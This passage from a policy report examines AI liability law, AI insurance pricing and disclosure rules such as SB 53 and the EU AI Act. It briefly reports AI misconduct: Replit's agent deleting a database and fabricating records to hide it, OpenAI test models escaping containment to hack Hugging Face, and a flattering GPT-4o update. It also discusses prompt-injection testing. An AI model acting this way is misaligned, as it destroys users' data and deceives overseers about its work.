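The scheme also weakens manufacturers' incentive to design safer vaccines. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars lawsuits claiming that a vaccine should have had a safer design. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept up with scientific advances. A regulator at least has to approve each vaccine before sale, but no American regulator does that for AI models. A fund with the same immunity would therefore give AI developers less reason to adopt safeguards, unless the levy fell as a product became safer.

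### Europe's directive and the American bills

The EU still requires a defect but has made defects easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

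A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to produce an alternative design. Courts consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to learn after release. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

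Under the directive's state-of-the-art defence, a developer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. A developer could not use this defence for prompt injection, which is a known problem. It could argue instead that the public is not entitled to expect an agent that can never be tricked, and the grocery customer's claim would probably depend on whether a court accepted that argument.

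Under the directive, a developer stays responsible, while it controls the product, for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply necessary security updates. A product is not defective merely because a better one appears. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which may help some chatbot users, but leaves purely financial loss to other laws. The European Commission also proposed rules to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

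American legislators disagree about whether to expand or limit developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers, largely on the familiar grounds of bad design and poor warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers when a professional such as a doctor uses their system, provided they publish certain information about it. California has passed a narrower law that, since January 2026, has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

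### Is a chatbot a product?

American developers often argue that product liability does not apply to them. The doctrine traditionally covers tangible goods, not services, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, and courts have usually refused to treat ideas and words as products.

The first important ruling on chatbots came in a case about Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech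 protected by the First Amendment. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as part of a trend in which courts examine the design of chatbots as they had already examined the design of social media.

Conway's distinction is more useful for claims about defects than for claims about inherent hazards. A company can add age checks without making its characters worse at conversation. But if an adult is harmed because a character is warm, attentive and convincing, the claim is much more about the words themselves, and she did not rule that product liability covers it. The National Law Review notes that she later refused to certify an early appeal, and the case settled before a jury could decide whether the app was defective.

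Other developers still dispute the point. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI told the court in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. The Superior Court of California has grouped similar suits as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), though that title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. By December there were 33 such suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

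Some claimants avoid the question by suing under other laws. In November 2026, four non-profit groups sued five AI developers over agents that had allegedly broken into other organisations' systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a California court order to change the companies' conduct. Such an order could prevent later break-ins but would not compensate the organisations already affected.

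### When the developer cannot pay

Even a claimant who wins can collect only what the defendant can pay. Character Technologies, once valued at $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It listed assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), relaying figures that 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company named "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators as contributing causes.

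Families who sued early did better than those who came later. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the families received or who paid. Having Google as a defendant probably made payment more secure.

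People with unsettled claims are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, and the claimants join its other creditors. In this case, the company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms gets the chatbot without responsibility for most past injuries, and the old claims attach to whatever money the sale brings in.

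That money is limited. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney bid another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets, bringing the total cash to $44.7 million. If lawyers, lenders and other creditors with priority took $25 million of it, and the remaining creditors had valid claims of $200 million, each would receive about 10 cents on the dollar. The $25 million and $200 million are invented, since the filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the company would treat the lawsuits.

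The court was due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had objected, mainly because the platform would be sold with users' private chats. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the attorneys general also wanted the buyer to provide the safeguards required by state law. The company has since said that it will not transfer minors' accounts and data. These conditions could protect future users, but they would not increase the money available for people who used the platform in the past.

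Liability also deters a developer less when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A company with $50 million in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $50 million of harm or $5 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger disaster. Suing others who share responsibility can help. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, for example, names the two founders personally. Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance before they release a model, so that money is available for claims.

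## The case for insurance

Insurance lets a company exchange a large, uncertain loss for a smaller payment it can plan for. A firm that runs delivery vans can't prevent every crash, so it pays an insurer each year, and the insurer compensates the people its drivers injure. Advocates of insurance for AI would treat inherent hazards the same way, since an insurer can price a hazard that nobody can remove. A company can use that price to judge whether its agent is worth running, and the insurer can compensate victims even if the company fails. The insurer can also refuse to cover companies that leave out basic safeguards.

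Advocates of AI insurance often cite electricity as a precedent. In 1894 property insurers, worried about fires from electrical equipment, helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which wrote safety standards and tested products against them. Its mark became a practical condition of insurance, and lawmakers later built some of its standards into electrical codes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) argues that insurers should do the same for AI agents. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells such insurance. Other contributors come from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

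### How an insurer sets a premium

A premium starts from the expected loss, which is the frequency of losses multiplied by their average cost. Suppose a company's agent handles a million tasks a year, one task in 500,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $20,000. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 1/500,000 × $20,000 = $40,000 a year

Trout and colleagues would then adjust this figure for the agent's design and the industry it works in. If good safeguards lower it by 20% and work in finance raises it by half, it becomes $48,000. The insurer adds a charge for uncertainty, mainly for the chance that many customers suffer losses together. A charge of 25% brings the figure to $60,000. If the insurer needs a quarter of every premium for expenses and profit, the customer pays

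$60,000 / (1 − 0.25) = $80,000

These numbers are invented, but they show how a premium can reach twice the expected loss without anyone overcharging.

Car insurers can estimate how often accidents happen from millions of past claims, but AI insurers have few claims to study. Those claims also go out of date quickly, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Trout and colleagues would therefore test each customer's own system. They would run trials under normal conditions to measure how often it fails, hire testers to attack it to see how bad a failure can get, and check usage records to see how many tasks it handles. Attack success rates can help set the price, but their accuracy depends on how well the testers imitate real attackers.

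An insurer can also charge less for safer designs. Trout and colleagues want an agent built like CaMeL to cost less to insure than one that relies on filters. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. A 25% discount would save the company in the example $20,000 a year. That might pay for better records and a sandbox, but it probably wouldn't cover the loss from security policies that halve the number of tasks the agent can complete.

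### When one model fails many customers

The charge for uncertainty can exceed the rest of the premium. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $100,000 loss. It expects 100 losses a year, totaling $10 million.

If the losses are independent, the total rarely strays far from that. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $100,000 ≈ $1 million

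Now suppose all the losses come from one model that every customer uses. The model has a 10% chance of failing in any year, and a failure causes losses on a tenth of the policies at once. Each customer still has a 1% chance of a loss, and the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average. But it now pays $100 million in about one year out of ten and nothing in the others.

The table adds a mixed case, in which independent losses account for $9 million of the expected total and a rare model failure accounts for $1 million. The table assumes that the insurer prepares for all but the worst year in 200 and that investors want a 10% yearly return on the capital they set aside.

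| Source of losses | Expected yearly loss | Claims to prepare for | Extra capital needed | Yearly cost of that capital per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | $10 million | $12.7 million | $2.7 million | $27 |
| Shared model, 10% chance of failure | $10 million | $100 million | $90 million | $900 |
| Mostly independent, plus a 1% chance of model failure | $10 million | $109 million | $99 million | $990 |

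The insurer needs the most capital in the mixed case, although the shared failure contributes only a tenth of the expected loss. Selling more policies doesn't help much. If the insurer doubled its customers, it would need only about 40% more capital to cover independent accidents, but twice as much to cover a shared failure that still hit a tenth of customers.

The danger is realistic because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more flattering and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that it encouraged delusions. Trout and colleagues still consider the current risk low or manageable because many businesses keep a second provider's model ready and developers can often fix faults quickly.

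For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits (the most a policy will pay) and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusion keeps the insurer solvent, but it leaves customers without cover when everyone's agents fail at once. It is also hard to apply, because an investigator has to work out whether a false answer came from the model or from the customer's own data, perhaps by running the same request on the model alone. Prompt injection would be especially hard to classify, because the weakness is in the model but the customer chose which accounts the agent could reach.

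### General liability insurers exclude AI

Most businesses never bought insurance specifically for AI. Their older policies neither mentioned nor excluded it, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies. Insurers had not priced the risk, and many did not know how much of it they carried.

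That is changing, as Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains. Verisk, whose standard wording most American general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.
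- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage in the part of the policy that deals with products and completed work.

Verisk defines generative AI as a trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code, so the exclusions cover agents as well as chatbots. The words "arising out of" also broaden the exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a company that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. If the AI's output later contributed to a worker's injury, an insurer could refuse the claim under CG 40 47. An insurer could also refuse a claim over the shopper whose agent ignored his nut allergy. He could still sue the developer, but the developer's general liability insurer would not pay.

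Large insurers moved quickly to exclude AI. Rosanes reports that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed by April to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents. By mid-2026 a review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states. State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. These figures do not measure how many customers have lost cover, because an insurer may file an exclusion and seldom use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

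Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. An accounting firm could have no cover for an error in a supplier's AI-written report.

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer might otherwise refuse a customer altogether. That is a fair point if the customer can buy the missing cover elsewhere. But in August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurance product replaced it. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO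 Says*). CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", since many businesses cannot do what they cannot insure. Such a withdrawal restrains careful and careless companies alike and gives neither a reason to improve.

### Policies written for AI

Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has offered aiSure since 2018. According to Insure Your Agent, a directory of such policies, aiSure pays out based on measured performance data. A customer whose system performs worse than the policy promises therefore doesn't need to wait for a lawsuit to be paid. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched liability cover for small and medium businesses in March 2026.

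Armilla sells AI liability insurance through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist risks, backed by the insurer Chaucer. Insure Your Agent describes Armilla's $25 million limit as per organisation on one page and per occurrence on another. A customer with three separate $25 million losses would receive $25 million under the first wording and might receive $75 million under the second.

AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, and established insurers back them. In February 2026, AIUC insured ElevenLabs' voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) lists the policy's triggers as data leaks and financial loss from hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. There is little public record of paid claims under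 any of these products, so buyers cannot yet see how insurers interpret the wording.

AIUC combines its insurance with a standard called AIUC-1, which has about 50 requirements. To earn a certificate, a company must reach set scores in tests that outsiders repeat every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. For example, AIUC-1 prescribes filters that check answers against sources to catch hallucinations. ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations.

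Quarterly tests suit a fast-changing hazard better than an annual questionnaire does. However, AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance, so a lenient standard could bring it more customers while the insurers behind it bore much of the cost. Those insurers therefore have good reason to demand strict tests. AIUC-1 also contains no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, even though the largest correlated losses could start with them.

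Whether a policy covers the three hazards in this report depends mostly on the loss they cause. Trout and colleagues find that dedicated policies typically cover hallucinations, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage. Prompt injection can cause several of these. A policy for data leaks may well pay if planted text makes an agent leak customer records, but if the text makes the agent send money to a thief, the customer needs wording that includes stolen funds.

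Coverage is less certain for an agent's unauthorised actions, because there may be no attacker. Replit's coding agent, told to freeze all changes, deleted a working database and invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. Trout and colleagues conclude that traditional policies do not adequately settle whether their exclusions apply to harm that an agent causes by deception or against its developer's wishes. A buyer would want the contract to mention such actions explicitly.

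Deceptive persuasion is the risk least likely to be covered. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline had to honour, a policy for hallucinations could have paid because a false statement had caused a loss of a definite sum. Such a policy would be much less likely to pay when a chatbot uses flattery and selective truths to talk someone into a bad decision. If that person is physically injured, the CG 40 47 exclusion removes the general liability cover too.

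### The record of cyber insurance

Advocates say insurers will make AI safer, and cyber insurance offers the closest test. Early cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that were soon out of date. As losses grew, they began to demand safeguards such as multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard practice. Trout and colleagues think the demand came late because insurers were competing for customers and had little leverage. If they had insisted earlier, they might have reduced the surge of ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until someone pays) in 2020 and 2021.

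Some cyber insurers did much better than others, as measured by the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out on claims. The gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that careful selection, required safeguards and good advice reduce losses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an insurer that turns away careless companies will pay fewer claims even if those companies stay just as careless. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance.

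Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are more sceptical and expect insurers to struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company, as they have in cybersecurity. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, largely accepts the difficulty. Cyber insurers have priced their total risk well and withstood even the NotPetya attack of 2017, which caused $3 billion in insured losses, but their profits are weak evidence that they can tell a safe customer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that an insurer can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it is worth. Even a crude premium that rises with use would make a developer hesitate before releasing a risky feature to everyone.

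Insurance can also make customers less careful because someone else pays for part of the damage, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Insurers limit it by making customers pay the first part of each loss and by refusing claims from those who dropped promised safeguards. They have less influence over criminals, who may attack more often if they expect an insurer to pay. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse of AI. This is a serious limit because most prompt injection and hacking with coding models would be criminal misuse.

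Cyber insurance covers only a small part of the damage from cyberattacks. Insured businesses recover 28% of their losses in an average breach. Across the whole economy, the share is between 1% and 10%. If AI insurance grows in the same way, most victims will still depend on the developer's money or their own.

### Compulsory cover and the nuclear model

Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance, as many already do with drivers. The usual model is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, utilities largely refused to build reactors because they could not get enough insurance against an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and divided the cost of a possible disaster into layers. Trout and colleagues give the present amounts:

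1. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage.
2. The nuclear industry together covers about $13 billion more, with every operator contributing, whoever had the accident.
3. The government takes responsibility for the rest.

If an accident caused $50 billion of damage, insurers and operators would pay about $13.5 billion. The operators' liability would end there, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for the remaining $36.5 billion.

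The shared second layer gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A mutual insurer, owned by its customers, backed the institute and gave discounts to operators that did well in the inspections. Serious incidents then declined sharply.

Nuclear power also provides the best answer to the objection that insurers can't price a hazard without a long record of losses. A 1981 analysis of nuclear insurers' premiums implied that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout recounts that later accident data showed the insurers' estimate was closer. But insurers have also missed risks that nobody had thought to ask about. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, many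 American policies covered terrorism at no extra charge.

AI developers would find the nuclear scheme harder to copy. More than 90 reactors share the $13 billion layer, while five AI developers splitting the same amount would owe $2.6 billion each. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that the parties might disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Investigators can trace a radiation leak to a reactor, but when criminals use a model to hack a hospital, the developer could blame the criminals or the hospital's old software.

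Trout argues that the design of a mandate matters more than whether there is one. A broad mandate, such as one requiring thousands of companies to buy about $100 million of cover for everyday harms, would change little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover against specific disasters, such as biological attacks, and would not let them use captives.

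Private insurers would probably not sell that much. They suggested to Trout that a few hundred million dollars of such cover might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, or $18 million to $30 million on a $300 million limit. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects no ordinary market for cover beyond about $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, or the government could make insurers pool the risk. A mutual could draw on the developers' engineers, but its members would be supervising one another, so outsiders would need to check that they were not too lenient.

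A government backstop would cover losses too large for any private insurance pool. After the September 11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism or raised prices so steeply that the cost of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. The US government then created a programme that shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard, whereas the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents has earned the government a modest profit. An AI backstop should therefore charge developers for protection and require safeguards from them.

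A simple compensation fund has a similar weakness. The United States pays for some oil spills from a fund that collects a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

Insurance raises the amount of harm that liability can deter, but an essay in Noema points out that a large enough disaster would exceed any plausible policy. A $2 billion policy gives a developer and its insurer a strong reason to prevent a $2 billion accident, but little additional reason to prevent a $200 billion one.

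### Harms without a claimant

Liability insurance pays only when a policyholder owes somebody compensation. In 2025 a California working group on AI suggested in a draft report that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, criticized the draft, arguing that insurance "likely will not work without liability". If propaganda from a chatbot shifts the opinions of millions of readers, most will not know it happened, and those who find out can't show a court what their old opinion was worth. Trout acknowledges that liability law can't address harms like this, and so insurance largely can't either.

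An insurer that expects no claims from a hazard has no reason to charge for it or require safeguards against it. A developer could therefore pass every audit, buy the highest coverage limit available and pay no extra premium for a model that was unusually good at changing how people vote.

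## The case for disclosure duties

An insurer that expects no claims from a persuasive model has no reason to find out how persuasive it is, but a government can require the developer to measure this and publish the result. Supporters of disclosure duties consider them most important for hazards that nobody can remove. When there is no fix to install, a customer must decide whether to use the system at all, and that depends on how large the danger is. Outsiders need the same information to judge whether the developer is doing enough to reduce the danger.

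Suppose a clinic is choosing an AI agent to sort its email. One supplier reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded in 1 of 50 test scenarios when the agent could only sort messages, and in 1 of 5 when it could also send them. The clinic could then buy the product and leave sending switched off. A warning that prompt injection is possible wouldn't help the clinic choose, because it applies to every product on the market.

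### Who can use the information

Individual users have little time and no way to check a developer's tests. They can act on a short statement next to the relevant setting about what might go wrong and how to avoid it.

An organisation that deploys an agent can use far more detail. It can compare suppliers, limit the agent's access, require staff to approve the riskiest actions and write the developer's figures into a contract. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' safety frameworks and say such assessments can also help deployers understand the liability they may inherit.

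Regulators can receive material that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, such as full test results. They can compare it with the developer's public statements, and can order changes if the law gives them that power.

The wider public acts mainly through journalists, researchers, investors and campaigners, who can expose a broken promise or press for a new law. One company's openness also puts pressure on its competitors. Stelling and colleagues note that when one developer commits to a measure, others find it harder to call it impractical.

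### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments and the results. A system card can contain all of this.

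The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

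Most of the harm from inherent hazards falls outside this definition. If a prompt injection attack stole $5,000 from each victim, one incident would have to hit more than 200,000 people to count. A criminal who directs a coding model step by step through a break-in is supervising it, so the break-in may not count either, however large the damage. A chatbot that changed millions of votes would not count because it would injure nobody and destroy no property.

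The duty to report incidents has similar gaps. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

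OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It also proposed a definition of a serious incident that covers conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, which would probably have included the July break-in.

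Even if an incident is reportable, the report might not help the clinic. Developers have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary for the legislature and governor, without naming the companies.

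The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definitions of catastrophic risk and reportable incidents as California's law, but generally gives developers 72 hours to report. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), notes that a new state office can also make rules under the Act. The office might use this power to ask for more detail.

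Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks a median score of 18% and found many phrases in them such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". They also think the law is unclear about what would violate a framework under SB 53.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a check by requiring annual independent audits of whether developers follow their frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). These audits depend on companies making clear promises, because an auditor can't easily tell whether a company has broken a vague one. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them.

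Critics want more than disclosure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that federal agencies should be able to set and enforce safety standards. Supporters see disclosure as preparation for such rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, argues that governments know too little to write good detailed rules but can't safely wait. SB 53 makes companies produce evidence in the meantime. That is a good reason to start with disclosure, but SB 53 will produce little evidence about hazards it does not cover. Congress may also override state AI laws for three years, under a draft bill reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

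### Europe's wider duties

The EU's AI Act covers more hazards, but much of the information it requires goes to officials and businesses. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, with exceptions for some open-source models. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, which would seem to include a known weakness to prompt injection. The clinic's software supplier should therefore learn about the weakness, but the clinic may not.

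Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* includes foreseeable harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if it can spread at scale. Unlike California's definition, it sets no minimum for deaths or financial damage.

One way to comply is to sign a voluntary Code of Practice. Before releasing a model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They must also assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so the code covers persuasion, which the American laws do not. But signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess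 or reduce systemic risk, and the Act requires officials to keep what they obtain confidential.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to inform the public directly. Providers must make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. These labels show people that a machine is speaking, but not how likely it is to change their minds. Later experiments test whether such labels protect anyone.

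| Rule | In force | Main recipients | Must the developer disclose an ordinary prompt injection risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Public and state officials | Only if it could cause a catastrophe |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public and state officials | Only if it could cause a catastrophe |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | AI Office and companies building on the model | Probably, as a known limitation |
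| Extra EU duties for systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | AI Office | Only if the harm could spread at scale |
| EU Article 50 | August 2026 | People who use or encounter AI | No |

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to a general duty to disclose hazards that nobody can fix. They require instructions that describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The recruiter's CV system would need such instructions from December 2027, but a general browsing agent usually would not.

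### Risk labels and system cards

Some developers already disclose more than these laws require. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for a few network-related features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and its coding assistant Codex. The label marks features whose risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. For instance, programmers see it in the setting that gives Codex internet access, beside an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate.

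The label reaches users at the best time, while they are making the decision. But it contains no measure of the risk, so users can't tell whether one labelled feature is ten times as dangerous as another. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use, but its announcement set no threshold. For an inherent hazard, removing the label would mean that OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable, but users might think the risk had gone.

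Anthropic has published more numbers. Its 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, broke down attack success rates by product surface (the setting in which the agent works, such as a coding tool or a computer screen), by number of attempts, and by whether extra safeguards were on. The rates ranged from 0% in a restricted coding environment to 78.6% after repeated attempts on an agent that operated a screen without safeguards. A deployer could learn from them that the choice of surface mattered greatly. VentureBeat compared the card with competitors' documents when it was released.

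OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores for prompt injection but did not break them down by surface or number of attempts. In its card for Gemini 3, Google called the model "our most secure model yet" and described improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute attack success rates. Google DeepMind had published such rates for earlier Gemini models in a 2025 research paper, so it knew how to measure them. Meta's 2025 paper on LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source safeguards, compared attack success with and without them. Those figures help companies that build their own agents but do not measure the risk of using Meta's assistant.

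### Why the figures cannot be compared

Two companies that publish attack success rates may have measured different things. Suppose testers make 10 attempts in each of 100 scenarios and succeed 25 times, across 20 scenarios. The developer can truthfully report 2.5% per attempt or 20% per scenario. If it reports 2.5%, a competitor that reports 5% per scenario will look twice as bad, even though attackers succeeded in 5% of the competitor's scenarios and 20% of the developer's.

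A rate of zero can mislead too. If the true success rate is 1.5% and the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is

(1 − 0.015)^200 ≈ 0.05

so a run of 200 failures does not rule out a rate of about 1.5%. The testers' skill matters even more, since a weak attacker makes any agent look safe.

A useful standard would require developers to state:

- the version of the product and the safeguards that customers get by default
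- what the agent could read and do
- who designed the attacks, how much time they had and whether they adapted to the agent's behaviour
- the number of scenarios, and the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in each
- what counted as success
- how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the same safeguards on

The last item prevents a developer from getting a perfect score with an agent that refuses every task. A standard for persuasion would need other details, such as the topic, the conversation length, the comparison group and how long the effect lasted. It would be even better if the same outside team tested every product, because developers could not then choose an easy opponent.

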